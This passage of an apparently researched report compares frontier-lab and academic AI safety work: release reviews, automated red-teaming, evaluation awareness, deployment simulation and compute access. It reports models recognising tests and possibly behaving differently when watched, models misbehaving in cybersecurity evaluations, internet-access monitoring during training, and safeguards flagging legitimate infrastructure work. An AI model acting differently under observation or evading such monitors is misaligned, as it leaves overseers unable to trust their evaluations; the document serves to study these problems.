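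| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Pages 55–58 (safeguards) and 81–89 (prompt injection) | Pages 127–131 | Safeguards in biology and cybersecurity |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Section 5.2 | Section 6.6.1 | Safeguards in biology and cybersecurity |

The analysis of internals shrank from about 30 pages in April to about five in September. In April it had its own section, which covered aggressive actions and attempts to cover up wrongdoing. One heading refers to "transgressive action" features, the same term used in research on sparse autoencoders. In September Anthropic put the analysis under a heading about the reliability of its alignment assessment, which suggests that its main purpose had become checking the other tests.

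OpenAI is more explicit about which results count. For biology, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, separates the evaluations "used to assess" the High and Critical levels from "additional informational assessments." It makes similar divisions for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. All three areas concern capabilities. The card covers safeguards separately, so resistance to attack can affect whether OpenAI considers a risk sufficiently reduced, but not how dangerous OpenAI rates the model.

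GPT-5.6 went through the same procedure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three versions as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI released them in July with matching safeguards. The card's introduction justifies the release by the ratings and safeguards, and does not mention the model's improved resistance to GPT-Red. The timing of the launch had another cause. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that the company had shown its plans to the US government and, at the government's request, began in June with a small group of trusted partners.

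Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon also includes jailbreak tests, but the best-documented effect of Google's attack research is still on how it trains Gemini. There is no public evidence that a prompt-injection result has delayed a Gemini release.

For other methods there is no public evidence of any effect on a release:

- Neither the Mythos Preview card nor the Fable 5.1 card has a section on data attribution, although Anthropic has used influence functions in its research.
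- Neither has a section on unlearning.
- Both cards mention classification among the methods for filtering training data, but where Anthropic describes that filtering it does not specify which subjects it removed, if any.
- Analysis of internals informs Anthropic's assessment of alignment, but the company has not named a finding from it as the reason for releasing or withholding a model.

Labs may use these methods privately in ways that affect releases.

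### What a release review requires

Reviewers need results quickly. When early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable, Anthropic for the first time set aside 24 hours to check a model's alignment before letting staff use it widely. The model passed, and internal use began on February 24. The time between models is also short. Anthropic published the Fable 5.1 card 69 days before launching Fable 5.2, and OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card 75 days before the GPT-6.2 card.

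An automated attack suits this schedule because it can start as soon as there is a model to query. Influence functions and sparse autoencoders take longer to set up. The curvature estimates and training gradients that influence functions use are specific to one set of parameters, and an autoencoder trained on one model's activations may not fit the next. Anthropic ran most of the tests in its cards on the final version of each model, so any preparation that takes weeks would have to start on an earlier version and might be out of date.

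Reviewers also need a threshold that the developer sets in advance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers' policies commonly include conditions for halting development and schedules for evaluations. Google DeepMind's policy is the *Frontier Safety Framework*, and OpenAI's is the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's framework rules out deploying a model rated High until safeguards sufficiently reduce its risks, and it also requires safeguards during development for a model rated Critical.

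Anthropic's thresholds describe abilities in words. A model at CB-1, the first level for chemical and biological weapons, could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and acknowledged some uncertainty.

Staff must then decide whether a set of scores shows such an ability. In one exercise, Anthropic had teams use Mythos 5.2 on difficult research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports produced with Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model fell short of CB-2 but asks what higher number would have triggered it.

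A lab may also decide that a score in a threshold's range doesn't show that the model has crossed the threshold. A version of Mythos 5.1 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals scored in the range Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test no longer seemed to tell strong models apart, and because the people being manipulated were simulated.

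Results should be comparable across models, but reusing a test makes it less informative. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks that use known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

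At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. Anthropic's external testers contribute to its launch decisions. In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot that brings four outside organizations, including the interpretability startup Goodfire, into the company to assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The pilot may give interpretability researchers outside the lab a more direct way to influence a release, but it is too new to have a record.

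### Reviews before the public release

Developers now review models before their own staff use them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides model development into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, the company trains models without internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, software stops the job, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

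OpenAI also wants each major reinforcement learning run to have a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and offers early guidelines rather than a finished standard. If safety cases become routine, more methods could gain a formal role, because a finding about the model's internals could support one step of the argument without needing its own threshold.

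Developers have changed some decisions because of evidence from models in use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before it restored limited access. Anthropic likewise raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" for Mythos 5.1 after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations, but it still released the model.

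### When models suspect a test

A pre-release test is useful only if the model behaves the same way after release. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and OpenAI acknowledges that this has affected the results of alignment evaluations.

Anthropic measures test awareness partly from a model's internals. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews the transcripts of its automated behavioral audit, and a judge scores each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, the share of transcripts at that level was:

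| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Suppose an audit finds bad behavior in 1% of transcripts, and awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43%. If all the bad behavior occurred in the other 57%, and the two groups are otherwise alike, then a model that never suspected a test would misbehave about 1.8% of the time. If instead awareness prevented bad behavior in all of the 43%, the rate would be 44%. Awareness could also have made the model behave worse, for example because it assumed nobody could be hurt. The 43% is compatible with all of these, which is why cheema criticizes Anthropic for not estimating the direction or size of awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behavior.

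One way to estimate how test awareness affects a model's results is to suppress its internal representation of being tested and run the test again. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview has a section on inhibiting these representations, starting on page 137. This may be the most important use of interpretability in release reviews so far, since it helps reviewers judge how far to trust their other results. The method still depends on finding the right representation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

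OpenAI's main approach is to make the tests look like real use. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who allow their data to be used for improving models and removes identifying information. It then deletes the old model's last response, has the new model write a replacement, and counts how often the new responses show each kind of bad behavior.

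GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests and 5.1% of simulated ones. It classified traditional tests, which mostly consist of synthetic examples, as tests almost 100% of the time.

OpenAI checked whether the simulation predicts what happens after release. It used about 1.3 million conversations from several GPT-5-series models, and for GPT-5.4 it recorded its predictions for 20 kinds of bad behavior in advance. Across the models, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7. The worst errors were about tenfold. For behaviors whose rate changed substantially between models, OpenAI compared the simulation with two other ways of predicting the new rate: assuming the rate would stay the same, and testing on deliberately difficult prompts. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating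 deployment*, reports that the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 comparisons with one and in all 4 with the other. In June 2026, OpenAI used the difficult prompts for its system cards and launch decisions, and had also begun to use the simulation to inform them.

The simulation cannot replace attack tests. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it. But an attacker can search for the rare input that causes the failure and use that input repeatedly.

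Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that change. To simulate the deployment of coding agents based on GPT-5.5, OpenAI used 120,000 sessions its employees had with GPT-5.4 and had another model generate the tools' responses. When that model could see the original session and a copy of the code, a judge could distinguish simulated sessions from real ones no better than by guessing.

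Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings." A commentary titled *GPT-6 Astra* goes further, arguing that some of the behavior OpenAI presented as better aligned may be a warning sign.

Outside researchers can repeat part of the simulation. OpenAI tried it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, and the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with its own recent data. That is accurate enough to identify the better of two models more often than chance, but an outside auditor would still need access to the new model before release.

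## Routine engineering or research: the cases compared

Nearly every case mixes research with engineering, so a single label for each would leave out too much. The table instead compares the cases on the four questions from the opening section.

| Case | Did the algorithm change? | Did scale show something new? | Could outsiders repeat it? | Did it affect a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Yes: a new treatment of correlated tokens, and gradients shared among queries | Yes: influence moved from shared words to shared themes | The method, yes. The findings about Anthropic's models, no | No public evidence |
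| Sparse autoencoders | Somewhat: fixes for dead features, most with earlier relatives | Partly: rare concepts needed larger autoencoders, but features also died on GPT-2 small | On open models, yes. On Claude or GPT-4, no | Informs Anthropic's alignment assessment, but no known decision |
| Attacks on Gemini | Little: mostly published attacks with a new goal | Not tested | The attacks, yes. The retraining, no | Went into the training of released models |
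| GPT-Red | Somewhat: known parts in a new combination | Unknown: no smaller run of the same recipe | Small attackers, yes. GPT-Red, no | Supplied training material for GPT-5.6 |
| Unlearning | Yes, mostly through work outside the labs | Relearning untested above 9 billion parameters | Yes | No public evidence |
| Filtering and removable modules | Yes: filters for single tokens, and parameters reserved for one subject | Yes, up to 5 billion parameters: removal improved with size | Yes, and outsiders trained the largest public models | Developers filter data, but no known decision depended on it |
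| Malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss | Little: known techniques with a stronger attacker | Not tested | Partly: the weights are public, but OpenAI's software and data are not | Yes: it contributed to the decision |

Novelty is a poor guide to how much a lab's work matters for safety in practice. Influence functions and removable modules both required new algorithms, but no developer has tied a release to either. The attacks on Gemini and gpt-oss used mostly familiar techniques, yet the Gemini results went into a product and the gpt-oss results went into a release decision.

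The evidence is weakest on the effects of scale. The studies of influence functions, autoencoders and filtering each ran the same experiment at several sizes, so they can show what changed with scale, but there is no such comparison for GPT-Red.

### Academic ideas and company machines

One view is that academics had the ideas and the labs supplied machines and labor. Allen and Taufer come close to this view when they describe academics "developing ideas that later scale" and companies running systems that few universities can match. In its strongest form, the argument is that the methods would still exist without the labs, though only on smaller models, while the labs would have had much less to scale without the academic papers. Anthropic's own researchers gave the view some support when they described engineering as the real challenge in scaling autoencoders.

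The attack on gpt-oss fits, since most of its effect came from steps that a small team could have copied.

Automated red-teaming does not fit the pattern of labs scaling academic methods, because a company had the idea and academics then developed it on small models. Sparse autoencoders are a mixed case, because Anthropic and several small groups arrived at them in parallel.

Some ideas about influence functions, such as the treatment of correlated tokens, also came during the scaling, whereas the view assumes that the ideas come first.

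### Scaling as research

A rival view is that approximations, training algorithms and findings that depend on scale are research results. Anthropic gave a version of this view in 2023, saying that most of the phenomena it cared about do not emerge in small models. The best argument for it is that a method's assumptions can fail as models grow, so getting the method to work on a large model and checking it there tests whether those assumptions still hold.

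Another argument is that most research is no more novel than this. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, asked human experts and AI models to solve eight open-ended AI research problems, then sorted the solutions by novelty:

- A "tuned" solution follows an existing recipe.
- A "composed" solution combines published parts.
- A "modified" solution changes the structure of at least one part.
- An "invented" solution contains a part that does not exist in the literature.

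The experts' solutions were 20% tuned, 72% composed, 8% modified and none invented. These were short projects with a single GPU, so the shares may not hold for research papers, but a definition of research that requires invention would exclude all of this work. Under the same labels, the new treatment of tokens in influence functions would count as modified, and GPT-Red as composed.

Influence functions fit this view best, since both the change in the algorithm and the finding about themes were new.

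The attack program for Gemini doesn't fit well in the research category. Repeating the attacks throughout development is valuable for a widely used product, but the program's main general lesson, about attackers who adapt, was already familiar.

Even when scaling a method is research, it may not require a frontier lab. In the work on influence functions, only the finding about themes needed a series of larger models and their training data.

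### Access instead of ability

A third position is that outsiders have the skills and lack the access. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from mid-2026, warns of a growing gap between lab employees and outside safety researchers. It lists five causes, from what its author expects to be the most severe to the least:

1. Labs never release their best models.
2. Labs use models internally for months before releasing them.
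3. Safeguards block outsiders' work but not employees' work.
4. Outsiders cannot afford to use the models as heavily.
5. Outsiders cannot fine-tune the models for their own tasks.

The British government has made a similar assumption. When the UK Sovereign AI Unit offered time on a national supercomputer in 2025, its *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* asked applicants for some evidence that their progress was "limited by scale of compute, not expertise."

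The position is strongest when it treats access as many separate things. *Let's have more partial insiders* distinguishes access to a model's weights, activations and gradients from access to its pretraining data, reward models and training environments. Many people who are not lab employees have some of this access, and the essay argues that these partial insiders do a lot of important work. That fits the mixed teams behind several of the papers on influence functions and filtering.

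The curriculum-trained attacker fits the access view well. Yin and colleagues could not use GPT-Red, but paid access to GPT-5.6 was enough for them to train an effective attacker. Similarly, after Google DeepMind publicly released autoencoders for Gemma, independent researchers quickly found uses for them and weaknesses in them.

Unlearning is an exception, because researchers inside and outside the labs have had the weights they needed since 2024. The obstacle is that nobody yet knows how to remove the targeted knowledge reliably.

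### What outsiders lack

"Academics could not have done it" can refer to at least five obstacles, and a team can overcome one and still face the rest.

**Compute.** *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that accepted papers on large AI models used a median of four GPUs, about as many as a typical academic can use at a time. The mean was 46, so a few projects used far more than the rest. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) reports that university clusters grow about 18% a year and industry's about 78%. At those rates, the ratio of industry to university computing capacity grows nearly eightfold in five years.

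Companies also train almost all of the leading models. They produced more than 90% of the notable models that Stanford's AI Index tracked for 2025, according to *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026). Allen and Taufer report that the research group Epoch AI found no notable models from academia in 2024.

A shortage of compute rules out some experiments, such as training the same model at six sizes, but it doesn't prevent influential work. The 2025 study of published papers found highly cited ones from institutions with modest resources, and *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for leading conferences on language processing.

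Researchers can sometimes work around closed weights by studying a proxy model. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025), Zhang, Deng and colleagues trained proxies on the same data as a target model and computed influence scores on them. These matched the target's scores well when both models belonged to the same family of architectures, even if their sizes differed. They did not match when the architectures differed, even if the proxy had learned from the target's answers. A university could therefore learn something about a closed model from a smaller one if the developer has disclosed the closed model's general design.

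The workaround for closed weights requires the training data. Zhang and colleagues assume full access to it, because attribution assigns a score to each training example. They point to laws that may make training data more transparent, including the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their data. Summaries would not help here, since the method needs the actual texts.

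**Production systems.** Outsiders have nothing like the collection of training tasks that OpenAI turned into scenarios for GPT-Red. They may also not know how labs train their current models, which makes it hard to design something that a lab could adopt. For this reason, Geodesic Research, a nonprofit in Cambridge, England, seeks advice from researchers at the labs. Its funding application on Manifund, a site for charitable projects, lists failure to coordinate with the labs as one of two likely reasons the project could fall short.

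**Staff time.** Allen and Taufer report that the US National Science Foundation funded 19% of proposals in fiscal year 2025, down from 26%. A researcher who writes average proposals would need more than five to win one grant, up from about four. The foundation's total funding held steady, so the money went to fewer, larger projects. Universities without staff to prepare budgets and reports leave that work to the researchers.

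### How far borrowed compute goes

Public programs now lend compute to researchers outside the labs. In the United States, the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a center to run the pilot's permanent successor. But an older program that shares supercomputer time is funded only until 2027, and researchers at the most research-intensive universities have used about three-quarters of the time on such national systems.

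Britain's AI Research Resource consists mainly of two supercomputers. According to the OECD, Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips and Dawn in Cambridge has 1,024 Intel chips. An official evaluation counted 414 projects from 43 universities (reported in Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). Capacity met demand during the period evaluated, though the evaluators saw early signs of a shortage. The government plans to make the resource 20 times larger by 2030. In a separate forecast, British demand for AI compute rises about thirtyfold by 2031.

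A rough calculation shows what these programs can pay for. Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and an Nvidia H100 GPU can sustain perhaps 400 trillion operations a second. For the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance*, which trained on 550 billion tokens, that gives

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ÷ 400 trillion ≈ 57 million seconds, or about 16,000 GPU-hours.

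The other estimates use the same method, with 20 training tokens per parameter. They treat all GPUs as H100s and convert dollars at $2.50 an hour, the price Jaffe and Sherburn use.

| Budget or training run | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Short project on Britain's public supercomputers | Up to 10,000 |
| Four GPUs for an average project of 161 days | 15,500 |
| An Anthropic fellow's compute for four months | 24,000 |
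| British government grant of compute to Geodesic | 200,000 |
| Largest GRAM model, 5 billion parameters | 2,100 |
| One *Deep Ignorance* model, 6.9 billion parameters | 16,000 |
| A 70-billion-parameter model | 410,000 |

The first figure comes from UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a call for applications that gives each project three months to use its hours and does not fund staff. The fourth is converted from a UK AI Security Institute grant worth about $500,000, which Geodesic listed in its Manifund application.

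A typical academic project could thus barely train one model of the size used in *Deep Ignorance*, and only if its four GPUs ran constantly. A fellowship would provide enough compute for one, with some left over. Neither would provide enough for the several versions the study compared, and a 70-billion-parameter model is beyond all of these budgets.

### Scaling laws for data filtering

Kyle O'Brien, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, wrote in 2026 that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research had wanted to study scaling laws for data filtering but did not have enough compute. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to models of several sizes, that predicts how a result changes as models grow. For filtering, one would help researchers predict whether the method still works in a frontier model.

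Filtering training data is one of the clearest cases where outsiders had the idea, the skill and a completed experiment at one size, and lacked only the compute for the next. Each size requires training at least two models, one on filtered data and one on all the data. When training data grows in proportion to model size, ten times as many parameters take about a hundred times as much compute. A pair of 70-billion-parameter models would take roughly 820,000 GPU-hours, or $2 million. Isambard-AI could train the pair in about six days if it ran nothing else.

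A smaller series, such as the one in the GRAM study, is affordable. A lab's help may still matter at that size, since Roland and colleagues thanked Anthropic for compute. But results from a series that stops at 5 billion parameters must be extrapolated a long way to reach frontier models, and lab-linked researchers have not published a series that extends further.

Outside groups have also completed some large projects. *Deep Ignorance* trained several models from scratch. Goodfire collected billions of activations from a trillion-parameter model, and Geodesic runs most of its experiments on Nemotron 3 Super, an open-weight model with 120 billion parameters.

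These projects differ in what they can replace. Goodfire and Geodesic avoided most of the compute by working with models that other companies had already trained. Geodesic is moving from full pretraining toward midtraining, a stage in which a nearly finished model trains on selected documents. Its researchers found midtraining was enough for their purposes, and lab researchers advised them that it would be easier to adopt. But midtraining can't be used to answer the question about filtering, because Nemotron has already trained on the text its developer chose.

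While seeking funding on Manifund, Geodesic described itself as the only organization outside the frontier labs in a position to do open pretraining research on safety at scale. The runs behind *Deep Ignorance* are evidence against a strict reading of that claim, but the number of such groups is clearly small.

The labs may already know the answer. O'Brien finds it hard to reconcile his team's and Anthropic's positive results with OpenAI's negative ones, and has called for more public, fully transparent research.

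### When AI systems write the code

Much of what labs added was difficult programming, such as splitting an autoencoder across hundreds of GPUs. AI agents reportedly now do a large part of the labs' research and development, and outsiders can buy access to many of the same models. If agents can do this programming, this part of the labs' advantage should shrink.

There are signs that it has. O'Brien says that the Geodesic team spends about an hour writing a detailed plan for Anthropic's Fable model and gets a significant speed-up on projects with long training runs. But O'Brien reports that Fable's safeguards flag ambitious infrastructure work, especially the analysis of records showing how a program uses its GPUs, and that this work then goes to a weaker model. Starting and monitoring training runs caused no problems. The safeguards therefore interfere with the engineering that large experiments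 need most.

TasteVal tests what happens to the rest of research once the programming is taken care of. An AI model or a human expert designs experiments, and a fixed AI system, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one H100. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline. The main measure is

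compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needed ÷ GPU-hours the model needed, to reach the same score.

If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and a model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Opus 5.5 and the experts differed more in cost than in efficiency. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and an attempt by an expert cost $9,123, including pay at $119 an hour. The GPU accounted for at most $100 of either figure. For experiments of this size, people's time is the main expense, and using AI agents cuts the total cost by a factor of about 30.

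In a separate test, Opus 4.8 designed the experiments and wrote the code by itself. It did about as well as when the two roles were split, with multipliers of 0.80 and 0.84. A small group could therefore buy experimental work close to an expert's for $101 an attempt.

TasteVal leaves out much of what made the safety cases hard:

- It does not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. Every task came with its problem.
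- It does not compare programming ability, because the same system wrote the code for people and models.
- It does not involve large systems. Every experiment ran on one GPU, so none required splitting a model across machines.
- Nearly all of its results depend on a clear score that takes minutes to compute.

The last limitation matters most for safety research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts had not attempted the harder version. But one would expect a drop if models are better at improving a score than at deciding what to measure, which was the main problem in unlearning.

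None of the 540 solutions by AI models contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' solutions. This is weak evidence about whether experts or models would have better ideas over a longer project.

Another reason to doubt that AI agents will close the gap is that the labs have them too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that when companies compete, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold if both sides benefit equally from the same trick. If agents doubled the value of every GPU-hour, a team with 4 GPUs would gain the equivalent of 4 more, and a lab with 40,000 would gain 40,000. Agents could, however, let a small team finish more of the experiments that its compute allows, which include most unlearning tests and many attacks on open-weight models.

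Agents also cannot supply a closed model's weights, its training data or a company's production tasks. The remaining obstacles are then mostly access, which a lab can grant, and money for compute.

Labs may also have better agents than outsiders do. The essay on model access guesses that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months, and argues that a fixed delay matters more as progress speeds up. In a forecasting model it uses as an illustration, when the best internal system makes software research 84 times faster, a system three months older makes it about 9 times faster, and one six months older about 3.3 times. The essay's author expects these figures to overstate the gap, because much outside work is in areas where AI helps less than in software.
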